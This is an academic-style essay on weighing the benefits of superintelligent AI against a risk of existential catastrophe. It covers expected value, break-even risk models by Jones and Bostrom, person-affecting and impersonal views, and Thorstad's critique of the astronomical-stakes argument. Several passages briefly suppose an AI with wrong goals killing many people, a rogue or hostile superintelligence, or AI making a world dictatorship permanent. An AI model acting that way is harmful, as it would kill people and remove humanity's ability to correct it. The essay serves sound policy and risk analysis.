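# Decision-making under extreme downside risk for transformative technologies

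## What kind of decision this is

Decision-making under extreme downside risk concerns choices that offer large benefits but carry some chance of irreparable disaster. The subject draws on decision theory, ethics and economics, and its standard examples are new technologies. A *transformative technology* is one that could change the economy and human life as much as industrialisation did, as synthetic biology might. Most recent work is about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), particularly *superintelligence*, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities.

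*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) describes both sides of that case, as assumptions to reason from rather than as forecasts. Cheap machines could take over almost all human labour, including scientific research. Economic growth might speed up by several orders of magnitude, and medicine might free people from ageing. The dangers are human extinction, the invention of a "doomsday device" that is cheap to build once anyone has thought of it, and a race in which developers skimp on safety in order to be first. The paper also distinguishes between wanting the benefits to arrive eventually and wanting them soon enough for people now alive to enjoy. A long wait may lose very little by the first standard but nearly everything by the second.

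### Now, never, later or in stages

A society with such a technology within reach can go ahead now, later, in stages, or never. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) first considers only now and never, so the choice depends on whether the benefit is worth the risk. He then allows waiting, which makes the choice also depend on how fast safety work reduces the risk and what people lose in the meantime. Later he adds tests that give some information about how dangerous the system is. He argues that the decision-maker should then choose a policy rather than a launch date, launching early if the tests go well and continuing to work if they don't.

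In *staged development*, a government takes limited steps and allows each one only if the evidence from the last is good enough. It can't say beforehand when the final step will come, or whether it will. This differs from simply deciding to wait ten years, which fixes the date whatever the government learns in the meantime.

The boundaries between the options are blurred. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard superintelligence as an almost certain doom, want a global ban under a treaty of unlimited duration. Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, even though such a ban sounds like "never". "Now" assumes a single moment of launch, and he grants that there may instead be a series of incremental advances and deployments. No one controls the date, either. Firms and states want different things, and an attempt to secure the ideal timing could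 produce a much worse one. Bostrom therefore says that his timing results don't by themselves imply any particular policy.

### Expected value

The usual starting point for comparing options is *expected value*, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that, on the decision-maker's scale, forgoing a technology is worth 100, a successful launch is worth 200, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, launching has an expected value of 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 0 = 180, so by this measure it is better than forgoing the technology. If success were worth only 105, launching would have an expected value of 94.5, and forgoing the technology would be better.

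The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent in both versions, so whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much better success would be than the alternative, and how much worse catastrophe would be.

Expected value treats a certain 100 as equal to a coin toss between 0 and 200, which many people dislike. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. People disagree about whether humanity should go by expected value in a gamble it can lose only once, but nearly everyone in the dispute uses expected value as the baseline.

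### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Existential risk* is the probability of such a catastrophe. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts these catastrophes by what becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world with its civilisation intact but stuck in a terrible form. In an interview with Andy Fitch about the book, he described the collapse of civilisation as a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers for ever. He called the terrible civilisation "a world in chains", in which one totalitarian regime rules the whole globe.

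A permanent world tyranny can be classed with extinction, even though people go on living under it, because of how much they lose. Bostrom's *Existential risks*, an early paper on the subject, gives death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as examples of "terminal" outcomes for one person. The prisoner is alive but has lost nearly every life he might have led. A permanent world tyranny would do that to everyone, including people born centuries after the takeover, and an unrecoverable collapse would do much the same through poverty. This argument depends mostly on the loss being permanent. A tyranny that falls after forty years is horrific, as others in history have been, but it isn't an existential catastrophe.

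Existential catastrophe is hard to define exactly. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers several definitions, beginning with extinction alone. Humanity will eventually die out, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the definition has to specify *premature* extinction. It also has to allow for successors, since the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by beings with our intelligence and capacity for feeling need not be a loss. Even with these changes, a definition based on extinction leaves out tyranny and the collapse of civilization.

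Perhaps we could define an existential catastrophe as any event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. But nobody living just after a takeover could then be certain that it qualified, because the regime might yet fall. Helping a pedestrian across the road would also count as an existential catastrophe if it started a chain of accidents that led to a world tyranny a century later. Greaves thinks we could accept this result, since it wouldn't give anyone a reason to stop helping pedestrians, but because of it she leans towards measuring the loss by what the evidence supports at the time.

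Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She deliberately leaves "large" vague, and would accept a threshold of either 50 or 90 percent. Her definition is close to an earlier one, also based on expected value, that Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015).

Most of the literature speaks of lost potential instead, and Greaves uses an imagined case to test what that could mean. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, with about a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth 5, and freedom was certain before the takeover. Expected value drops from 100 to 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95, but the best possible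 future is still worth 100. If "potential" means the best possible future, the takeover has cost humanity no potential at all, which can't be right. Greaves concludes that potential, sensibly understood, is the same as expected value.

Her definition implies that "never" may not be the safe choice. If a technology would make the future vastly better and has a fair chance of arriving safely, an event that permanently rules it out may remove a large fraction of expected value, and so count as an existential catastrophe itself. Greaves derives this from a small abstract model, though she notes that one might not want to call the mere failure to reach some goal an "event". A permanent ban with an enforcement agency seems much more like an event than a mere failure does. Whether any actual ban would lose that much expected value depends on how likely the technology was to go well, and people who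 expect it to go badly will think a ban loses very little.

### Severity, probability and irreversibility

An outcome can be severe, probable or irreversible without being either of the other two.

Greaves describes a case that is severe but reversible. In this century a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people, more than the expected number who will live after 2200, and all of them live in unrelieved torture. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 the world goes on as it would have done. This outcome is extremely bad and wildly improbable. The suffering can't be undone, but the course of the world recovers, and that is the sense of "reversible" that matters here. A definition of existential catastrophe based purely on expected value would include the sadist's crime. Greaves suggests adding a condition of permanence to exclude it, because the cases that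 worry people in practice all involve damage that lasts through the whole future.

A new payroll system that is almost sure to crash on its first morning is an example of high probability alone, since the staff restart it by noon and everyone gets paid. A lightning fire that destroys the only copy of a mediocre poem is an example of irreversibility alone, since the fire was very unlikely and the loss is slight.

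An existential catastrophe is severe and irreversible by definition, however unlikely it is, so showing that a technology is unlikely to cause one doesn't rebut the concern that the harm would be permanent, or vice versa. Expected value accounts for severity and probability directly. It accounts for irreversibility partly through severity, because a permanent loss adds up to a larger one. On Greaves's account, most of what is bad about an early extinction or a permanent tyranny lies in the long stretch of time afterwards. But permanence also removes the chance to correct a mistake, and a sum over the outcomes of one immediate choice doesn't include the value of that chance. Economists use the term *option value* for what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more.

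The lack of second chances also means that scientists can't measure the probability of an existential catastrophe through repeated trials. Ord told Fitch that a scientist might need a thousand trials, with ten or so bad results, to pin down a risk of about 1 percent. Without such trials, probability can only mean how strongly the available evidence supports a claim. Ord concedes that estimates of this kind are less certain, less familiar to scientists, and open to overreaction.

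Irreversibility can also be invisible. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that advanced AI has made permanent. Only the inner circle knows this, and a resistance movement still has hope. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and discovering the truth later would be dreadful news but not a second catastrophe. Whether the definition matches this intuition depends on how expected value is calculated. If one simply updates on the news, which is called *conditioning*, expected value falls and the discovery looks catastrophic. Greaves prefers *counterfactual imaging*, which amounts to asking what the discovery would cause, and it doesn't cause the permanence it reveals. Likewise, a safety test that exposes a dangerous machine doesn't make the machine more dangerous.

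### Whose interests count, and what refraining costs

This leaves open whose good should count. On a *person-affecting view*, only the good of people who will exist regardless of the choice counts. On an *impersonal view*, the good of possible future people counts too. Extinction is terrible on either view because it would kill everyone alive, but the generations who would never exist add to the loss only on the impersonal view.

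This difference can change which option is better. In the earlier example, success was worth 200 and carrying on was worth 100, which could make sense for people whose own lives the technology would transform. But if we count thousands of later generations, and the alternative is to wait a few decades, launching today mainly brings the benefits forward a little, because those generations would get the technology either way. Success might then be worth 105, against 100 for waiting, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would make launching the worse choice.

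In his 2026 paper, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal analysis for other work. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this focus very uncharacteristic of a writer whose earlier work did so much to put the far future on the agenda. But the focus does draw attention to present deaths, which talk of extinction can obscure. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or some 62 million a year. A technology that cured ageing would save many of them. He therefore compares the decision about superintelligence to that of a heart patient who must choose between a dangerous operation and a disease that will kill him anyway. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy player can put the gun down.

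The comparison is apt for individuals, though 170,000 is closer to an upper limit on the lives lost per day of delay than to an estimate, since reaching it would require the technology to succeed and its cures to reach everyone at once. The comparison is much weaker for humanity as a whole. Everyone now alive will die without some medical revolution, but the species can continue without one, as it has through the deaths of all its previous members.

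That is why the *background hazard*, the yearly chance of death or of catastrophe if nobody launches the technology, means different things on the two views. On a person-affecting view it is mainly ordinary mortality, while on an impersonal view it is the yearly chance that something else ruins the future, such as an asteroid, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Ord holds that human-made dangers overtook natural ones with the atomic bomb, and Bostrom expects the total to keep rising as other powerful technologies appear. A successful superintelligence might help to contain these dangers. So refraining carries risks on either view, and they accumulate for as long as the wait lasts, whereas most of the risk of a launch comes at the launch. Fitch uses terms from Ord's book to describe the tension this can create for a single technology. *State risks*, which come from the world's current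 condition, are a reason to move quickly, and *transition risks*, which come from moving to a new condition, are a reason to take care.

Anyone choosing among the four options faces three questions. The first is how to weigh a chance of permanent catastrophe against the benefits and against the hazards of waiting. The second is how to picture the possible outcomes. Bostrom's rule of thumb, *maxipok*, is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. It is easiest to defend if possible futures cluster at near-zero or very high value with little in between, a claim called the *dichotomy*. The third question is what justifies caution in practice, whether as precaution, delay, development in stages, or a deliberate pause.

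## How much risk the benefits could justify

The *break-even risk* of a technology is the probability of catastrophe at which going ahead and refraining are equally good. In the earlier example, with 100 for forgoing the technology, 200 for success and 0 for catastrophe, it is 50 percent. With success at only 105 it is just under 5 percent. As long as catastrophe counts as zero, the general rule is:

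break-even risk = 1 − (value of refraining ÷ value of success)

Zero is a natural value for a quick death, which takes away the rest of a life and adds nothing bad. But zero is too high for a permanent tyranny under which people would be better off dead. Changing the value of catastrophe in the first example from 0 to −100 lowers the break-even risk from 50 percent to 33 percent. The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and Bostrom both calculate break-even risks for advanced AI, counting only extinction as the catastrophe. Their limits are therefore too high for anyone who expects outcomes worse than death.

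People can also state a break-even risk without calculating anything. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he writes that his might be as high as 0.02. By the rule above, this would mean he thinks a world with the answers is about 2 percent better than a world without them. Some readers mistook the figure for his estimate of the danger, but a person can accept a 2 percent risk while believing the true risk is 0.1 percent or 40 percent. He separately estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction, also at about 2 percent. He thought the race was at least about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

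Aaronson's Faust parameter is an honest statement of his preference, but it covers only one kind of benefit. We can't infer from it what he would risk for a cure for ageing or for an income fifty times as large. To estimate how much risk people would accept for benefits like these, economists start from what people already pay to avoid ordinary risks of death.

### Growth against extinction

Suppose an AI system raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent the United States has averaged for 150 years, but each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones asks how long a *social planner*, an imaginary decision-maker who maximises everyone's expected well-being, would run it. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version of his working paper in 2024.

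He assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, to keep the mathematics simple. The planner picks a number of years, T. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk, and each survivor then consumes c = c₀e^(gT) every year for ever, where c₀ is today's consumption per person and g is the growth rate. The planner maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of that consumption. Population size and the discount rate drop out because they scale the gains and losses equally.

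The utility function is a standard one in economics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

The parameter γ (gamma) measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists call it the coefficient of relative risk aversion, because someone who values her tenth dollar much less than her first will turn down fair bets. Some decision theorists add a further aversion to risk itself, but Jones doesn't. Jones sets the utility of death at zero, and the constant ū makes the utility of being alive positive.

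The size of ū comes from the *value of a statistical life*, the figure governments use to decide how much a safety measure is worth. In the United States it is around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, that is $250,000 per remaining year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

Whether the planner switches the AI on depends on how many years of consumption a year of life is worth. One year of use raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of losing life. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the expected loss is equivalent to 6 percent of consumption, so the planner switches the AI on. As people get richer, they value another year of life more highly relative to another rise in income. The planner stops using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption,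 because the expected loss then equals the 10 percent gain. In general, the planner stops when the value of a year of life reaches g/δ, where g is the proportional rise in consumption from a year of use and δ is the chance of losing life.

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the value of life rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold to raise it from six to ten. That takes 40 years of AI growth and carries a cumulative extinction risk of 33 percent. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2, the value of life rises much faster, and the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a cumulative risk of 4 percent. With γ = 3, the planner stops after about two and a half years, with a cumulative risk of 2 percent.

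If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the first year's risk is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption, while the gain is only 10 percent. The planner then never switches the AI on, whichever of these values γ takes. Jones says his two risk figures are "completely made up". With logarithmic utility, doubling the yearly risk changes the planner's choice from accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction to never using the AI, so this version of the model can't settle whether to build it. The model is more useful for showing how much the decision depends on γ.

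### Why a ceiling on utility matters

When γ is greater than 1, utility has a ceiling no matter how much a person consumes. With today's consumption set to 1 and γ = 2, the calibration gives u(c) = 7 − 1/c, so life today has a utility of 6 and infinite wealth would have a utility of 7, only a sixth more. Even if the alternative were to stay at today's standard of living forever, the break-even risk for infinite wealth would be 1 − 6/7, or about 14 percent. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing and prefers a γ above 1.

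In a richer version of the model, the planner faces a single extinction risk at the moment of launch. Refusing no longer means standing still, because without AI consumption still grows by 2 percent a year. This matters a good deal. With γ = 2, it halves the break-even risk for infinite wealth from 14 percent to 7, since people who refuse the AI are climbing towards the same ceiling anyway. Jones also assumes that 1 percent of people die each year without AI, and in some runs he lets a successful AI cut that to 0.5 percent. These are the break-even risks he gets:

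| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In a later set of slides, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) puts the limit at "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3. That fits the working paper's results for a γ of 3, but its results for a γ of 2 are higher, between 4 and 5 percent. Either way, growth alone justifies only a small risk once utility has a ceiling, and it hardly matters how fast the growth is. In an interview with Stanford GSB (2024), Jones said that 10 percent growth "would be just as good as a singularity", because everyone would end up as rich as Bill Gates.

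People with different incomes would still disagree, so there is no single break-even risk for humanity unless somebody decides whose valuation to use. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only two and a half years of her own consumption. She would want the AI switched on at a yearly risk of 2 percent, while the average American would want it left off.

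### When the benefit is longer life

Halving mortality raises the limit on acceptable extinction risk from a few percent to more than 25 percent. Extra consumption adds less to people's lives as they get richer, but a healthy year at 90 can be worth as much as one at 40. Jones says that mortality gains are "in the same units" as extinction risk, because a person can weigh the chance of dying of cancer directly against the chance of dying in an extinction.

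The figure of about a quarter comes mostly from lower mortality. The planner discounts future well-being by 1 percent a year for time and another 1 percent for the chance of dying, for a total of 2 percent. Halving mortality lowers the total to 1.5 percent. A steady stream of well-being is worth its yearly amount divided by the discount rate, so the break-even risk is 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 percent, before counting any gain in consumption. Higher incomes account for the small remainder in the table.

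In Jones's model, a planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less risk if AI brings only wealth. For infinite consumption with γ = 2, lowering the discount rate far enough cuts the limit on acceptable risk from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the limit from 30 percent to 91 percent, because every later generation gets the longer lives too.

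There are two reasons to doubt the 91 percent figure. First, Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. He argues that this assumption isn't essential, and gives a second example in which the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long. The limit there is 50 percent, which is still very high but far enough below 91 to show that the assumption about births matters. Second, both examples assume that without AI people would go on dying at today's rate indefinitely. If ordinary medicine would halve mortality within a century, refusing AI would mean only one century of shorter lives, and the break-even risk for a planner with a very long view would be far lower.

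Another limitation, which Jones acknowledges, is that his planner considers the certain death of 10 percent of people exactly as bad as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Many people think the second is worse, and they would accept less risk than he does.

### Bostrom's 97 percent

Bostrom leaves out consumption and counts only years of life. Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth minus the median age, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. Life expectancy would then be around 1,400 years. If launching the superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, which exceeds 40 as long as x is below 97 percent.

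The general version allows for a change in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death without superintelligence and m₁ the chance after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. With a constant chance of death m, a person can expect 1/m more years, so a quality-weighted life is worth q/m. Launching is better if:

(1 − x) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀, that is, x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

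With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400 and no change in quality of life, the limit is again 97 percent. If success raises remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit drops to 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If each of those 60 years is also twice as good, the limit rises to 67 percent.

Bostrom says that an early launch improves life expectancy even on highly pessimistic "doomer" assumptions. This is true if the risk is 80 or 90 percent, but not if it is 99 percent. He adds that x is the chance of extinction, not the chance that the machine has the wrong goals, and that some people might survive such a machine. One could read x as the expected fraction of humanity killed. But the inequality then applies only if the survivors get the 1,400 good years, which seems optimistic when the AI has just killed many people.

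### Is it really like surgery?

Bostrom uses these numbers to argue that a launch is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette. Whether he is right depends on what happens if humanity refuses to launch, what it gains if the launch succeeds, and whether years of life are the right measure.

Refusal is fatal to people now alive only if no other source produces a radical advance in medicine. If other research has a 20 percent chance of producing 1,400-year lives in time for people now living, refusing is worth 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 1,400 = 312 expected years, and the break-even risk drops from 97 percent to 78 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, the break-even risk drops to 49 percent. Bostrom's figure of 97 percent therefore assumes that the alternatives will almost certainly fail. He accepts the general point and says that a foreseeable breakthrough against ageing could justify a much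 later launch.

The inequality also compares launching now with never launching. A patient who would rather have an operation than never have it may still do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, and Bostrom's models of timing often favour some delay. A break-even risk of 97 percent does not justify launching today at a 50 percent risk if a modest wait would reduce that risk to 5 percent.

The risk a person could justifiably accept also depends on how long they would otherwise live. Suppose a successful launch would give everyone 20 more years. A woman with five years left would gain life expectancy if the launch carried any risk of death below 80 percent, but her granddaughter, with 60 years left, would gain only if the risk were below 25 percent. The launch resembles an operation for the grandmother but is closer to a gamble for the granddaughter, who, unlike a patient, may have no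 say in whether it goes ahead.

It is less clear that success would bring long life. A superintelligence could do what its makers want and still fail to cure ageing, or cure it for only some people. Yet the break-even risk stays surprisingly high even if long life is unlikely. If a successful launch had a 10 percent chance of leading to 1,400-year lives and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, people would have an expected 176 years of life after it, and the break-even risk would be 77 percent. With a 1 percent chance of such long lives, the break-even risk would be 25 percent. I suspect most people would not accept a one-in-four chance of dying this year for a 1 percent chance at a cure for ageing, which is a reason to re-examine how the calculation values very long lives.

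The inequality gives the 1,400th year of life the same weight as the first, and many people wouldn't. Bostrom allows for this in his later models with a mild curvature, 0.26, from health economics. In a choice between 40 years and 1,400, this lowers the break-even risk only to about 93 percent. Impatience lowers it more. At a yearly discount rate of 3 percent, which he treats as a medium value, the break-even risk is 1 − (0.03 + m₁)/(0.03 + m₀), or 44 percent. That puts Bostrom's result much closer to Jones's 25 to 30 percent than the headline figures suggest. Both results come mainly from lower mortality, but Bostrom and Jones assume different falls in mortality and different discount rates.

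One can also work backwards from a gut feeling about acceptable risk. Someone with 40 years left who would accept at most a 20 percent risk of death for a 1,400-year life values that life at 50 ordinary years, since 0.8 × 50 = 40. That isn't obviously irrational. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, a person who has reached about seventy has had a full life, and further years add little. If so, most of the benefit of launching would have to come from better years rather than more of them.

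Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people who hold it confuse old age with the pain, illness and loneliness that now come with it, all of which a successful superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but the 97 percent depends on how one should compare a fifth century of life with the decades a young person already expects, and the study offers little evidence about that.

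### What reducing the risk is worth

A risk worth taking can also be worth spending a great deal of money to reduce. A heart patient who agrees to an operation will still pay for a better surgeon if he can. In the paper that accompanies his 2025 slides, Jones assumes somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much of its income a country should spend on making the AI safer.

He begins with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. He doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount. But if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that comes to about 5 percent of GDP a year.

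This would be the value of removing the whole risk, but spending might remove only some of it. In Jones's baseline case, there is a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the total from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for the decade. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the figure is 8.3 percent. These results give no weight to future generations. They are so large because the remaining life of an average American is worth about 180 years of consumption.

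Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 percent. The optimal spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in about 65 percent of the runs, but zero in a third of them. Spending nothing is optimal if the risk is small enough or if money does too little to reduce it, and cutting either the risk or the effectiveness of spending to a fifth of its baseline value is enough to produce that result. When Jones let the initial risk range up to 10 percent, average optimal spending rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

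The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending. Jones lets the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate fall anywhere between 0 and 99 percent, with every value equally likely. This range reflects ignorance rather than experimental evidence, so the average spending figure of 8 percent of GDP shouldn't be treated as a budget. It is easier to accept his more modest conclusion that spending a third of 1 percent of American GDP, or about $100 billion, is readily justified. Even that depends on finding something useful to spend it on, and Jones's own suggestions, such as slowing down to invest in safety research or concentrating on narrow medical AI, are tentative.

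## Whether the loss of future generations counts

Bostrom's 97 percent and Jones's spending figures consider only people now alive. On the impersonal view, the loss of future generations counts too, and it may be far larger than the loss of everyone now alive.

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with a war that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, although it would kill only about 1 percent more people. On this view, most of the difference must lie in the loss of the future that extinction would prevent.

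### The argument from astronomical stakes

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, applies this thought to the pace of technology. His argument has four premises:

1. If humanity survives, an enormous number of people could live good lives.
2. Their good counts, whenever they live, and it adds up.
3. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, while a delay would prevent only a small fraction of them.
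4. We should do whatever has the highest expected value.

It follows that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs a very long delay.

Bostrom supports the first premise with an estimate based on the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. He says only the huge scale of these numbers matters, not their exact values.

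The second premise doesn't require utilitarianism. Someone who cares about friendship, character or beauty can accept it, as long as a significant part of what she values keeps growing with the number of people and she doesn't discount the future much. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, an endless future of constant size is worth only as much as a hundred undiscounted years. Many philosophers reject such discounting because they don't see why the date of a pain should affect how much it matters.

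The argument ultimately favours reducing risk over haste, because galaxies last for billions of years and we could realistically delay their settlement by only years or decades. Ten million years is 1 percent of a billion, so Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

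A person-affecting calculation supports a much shorter delay for the same reduction in risk. For eight billion people, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. About 62 million people die every year. If a successful launch would prevent all those deaths, waiting about 15 months would lead to as many deaths as the one-point reduction in risk would prevent. The two calculations differ by a factor of nearly eight million, which is why people who agree about the danger of a technology can disagree widely about how long to wait.

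On the impersonal view, the main drawback of waiting is the background hazard. If other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of ruin each year, and a successful launch would remove them, a ten-year wait adds about one percentage point of risk. The wait is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of the launch by more than one point.

### Can the unborn lose anything?

The obvious objection to counting this loss is the person-affecting view. People who are never born are not deprived of anything, so Parfit's second war, which kills everyone, is only slightly worse than his first, which kills 99 percent. One can add that extinction would also end the cultures, sciences and unfinished projects that living people care about, which makes it worse than the death count suggests, but not millions of times worse.

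In 2003, Bostrom considered the view that the loss of future generations doesn't count. He wrote that if nobody now alive will live to enjoy a settled universe, each of them would lose about 40 years of life on average to extinction. He ranked that loss with poverty and disease, as very important but not enough to outweigh everything else. If some people now alive might survive that long, they have an enormous amount to gain, and the speed of technological progress matters a great deal to them. His 2026 paper develops the argument for this second case.

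The person-affecting view has an implausible consequence, though. Any large policy changes who meets whom, and therefore who is born. Suppose a government chooses a technology that makes life in 2300 grim but still worth living. The people of 2300 would not have existed under another policy, so the government has made none of them worse off. A strict person-affecting view then gives no reason to object to the choice.

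A more plausible version is that whoever will in fact exist counts, but there is no reason to ensure that anyone does exist. Someone who holds this view can object to leaving later generations under a tyranny while denying that their absence would be a loss. This version keeps the objection to the argument from astronomical stakes and makes the difference between extinction and other existential catastrophes important.

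### When survival is worth only one more century

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants that future people count and that expected value is the right standard, but he disputes the arithmetic. He argues against writers who believe both that existential risk is high, around 20 percent a century, and that reducing it has astronomical value.

He starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is:

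V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent a century, the whole future is worth four centuries. At 0.1 percent it is worth 999.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks alone. If humanity survives the century, it gains v and then faces the same future as before, so survival is worth v + V, which equals v/r. The cut raises the chance of survival by f × r. The gain is therefore:

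f × r × v/r = f × v

The gain does not depend on the risk r, because halving a risk of 20 percent removes ten times as much danger as halving a risk of 2 percent but protects a future worth only a tenth as much. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain only v, the value of one century.

The result looks even worse if we measure the cut in percentage points, as Bostrom does. Cutting a 20 percent risk by one point is worth 0.01 × v/0.2, or five years of human existence. Bostrom's figure of ten million years per point assumes that, if humanity survives the present, the risk in each later century will be only about one in ten million.

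Thorstad tests several assumptions that might restore the high value of reducing risk. If value grows steadily, so that the hundredth century from now is worth 100 times as much as this one, a 10 percent cut in a 20 percent risk is worth half a century at today's value. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. At a risk of 0.2 percent, these figures rise to 50 and 49,950, so assuming growth mainly strengthens the case for people who already think the risk is low. He also supposes that we could somehow cut the risk by 10 percent in every century forever. If the risk is 20 percent a century, that is worth only five-ninths of a century.

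### A short period of danger

The best reply is that the risk won't stay high. According to the *time of perils* hypothesis, usually traced to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has acquired dangerous technologies before learning to manage them, but if it survives the next few centuries, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out what this would do for a 10 percent cut in a present risk of 20 percent a century. The value depends on how long the danger lasts and on how safe humanity becomes afterwards:

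| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

So the reply has to assume that the danger will be short and that the later risk will be tiny. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of death every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first person to spend heavily on surviving today. The second person's precautions today will almost certainly be wasted, and they would do better to enjoy the time they have left.

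Sagan and Ord hope that risk will fall this steeply as humanity becomes wiser. Thorstad replies that they don't explain how wisdom could grow enough. A world government, for example, would have more reason than any one country to protect all of humanity, but India and China each contain more than 15 percent of the world's people. Even compared with a country that has only 5 percent, a world government's incentive could be at most twenty times as strong, while a fall in risk from 20 percent to 0.01 percent is a 2,000-fold reduction.

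Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but points out that danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas engineered diseases and rogue AI come from technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device that can push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. Societies in the model also spend the right amount on safety, which real societies clearly don't.

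Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes at about one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. A small Mars colony would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

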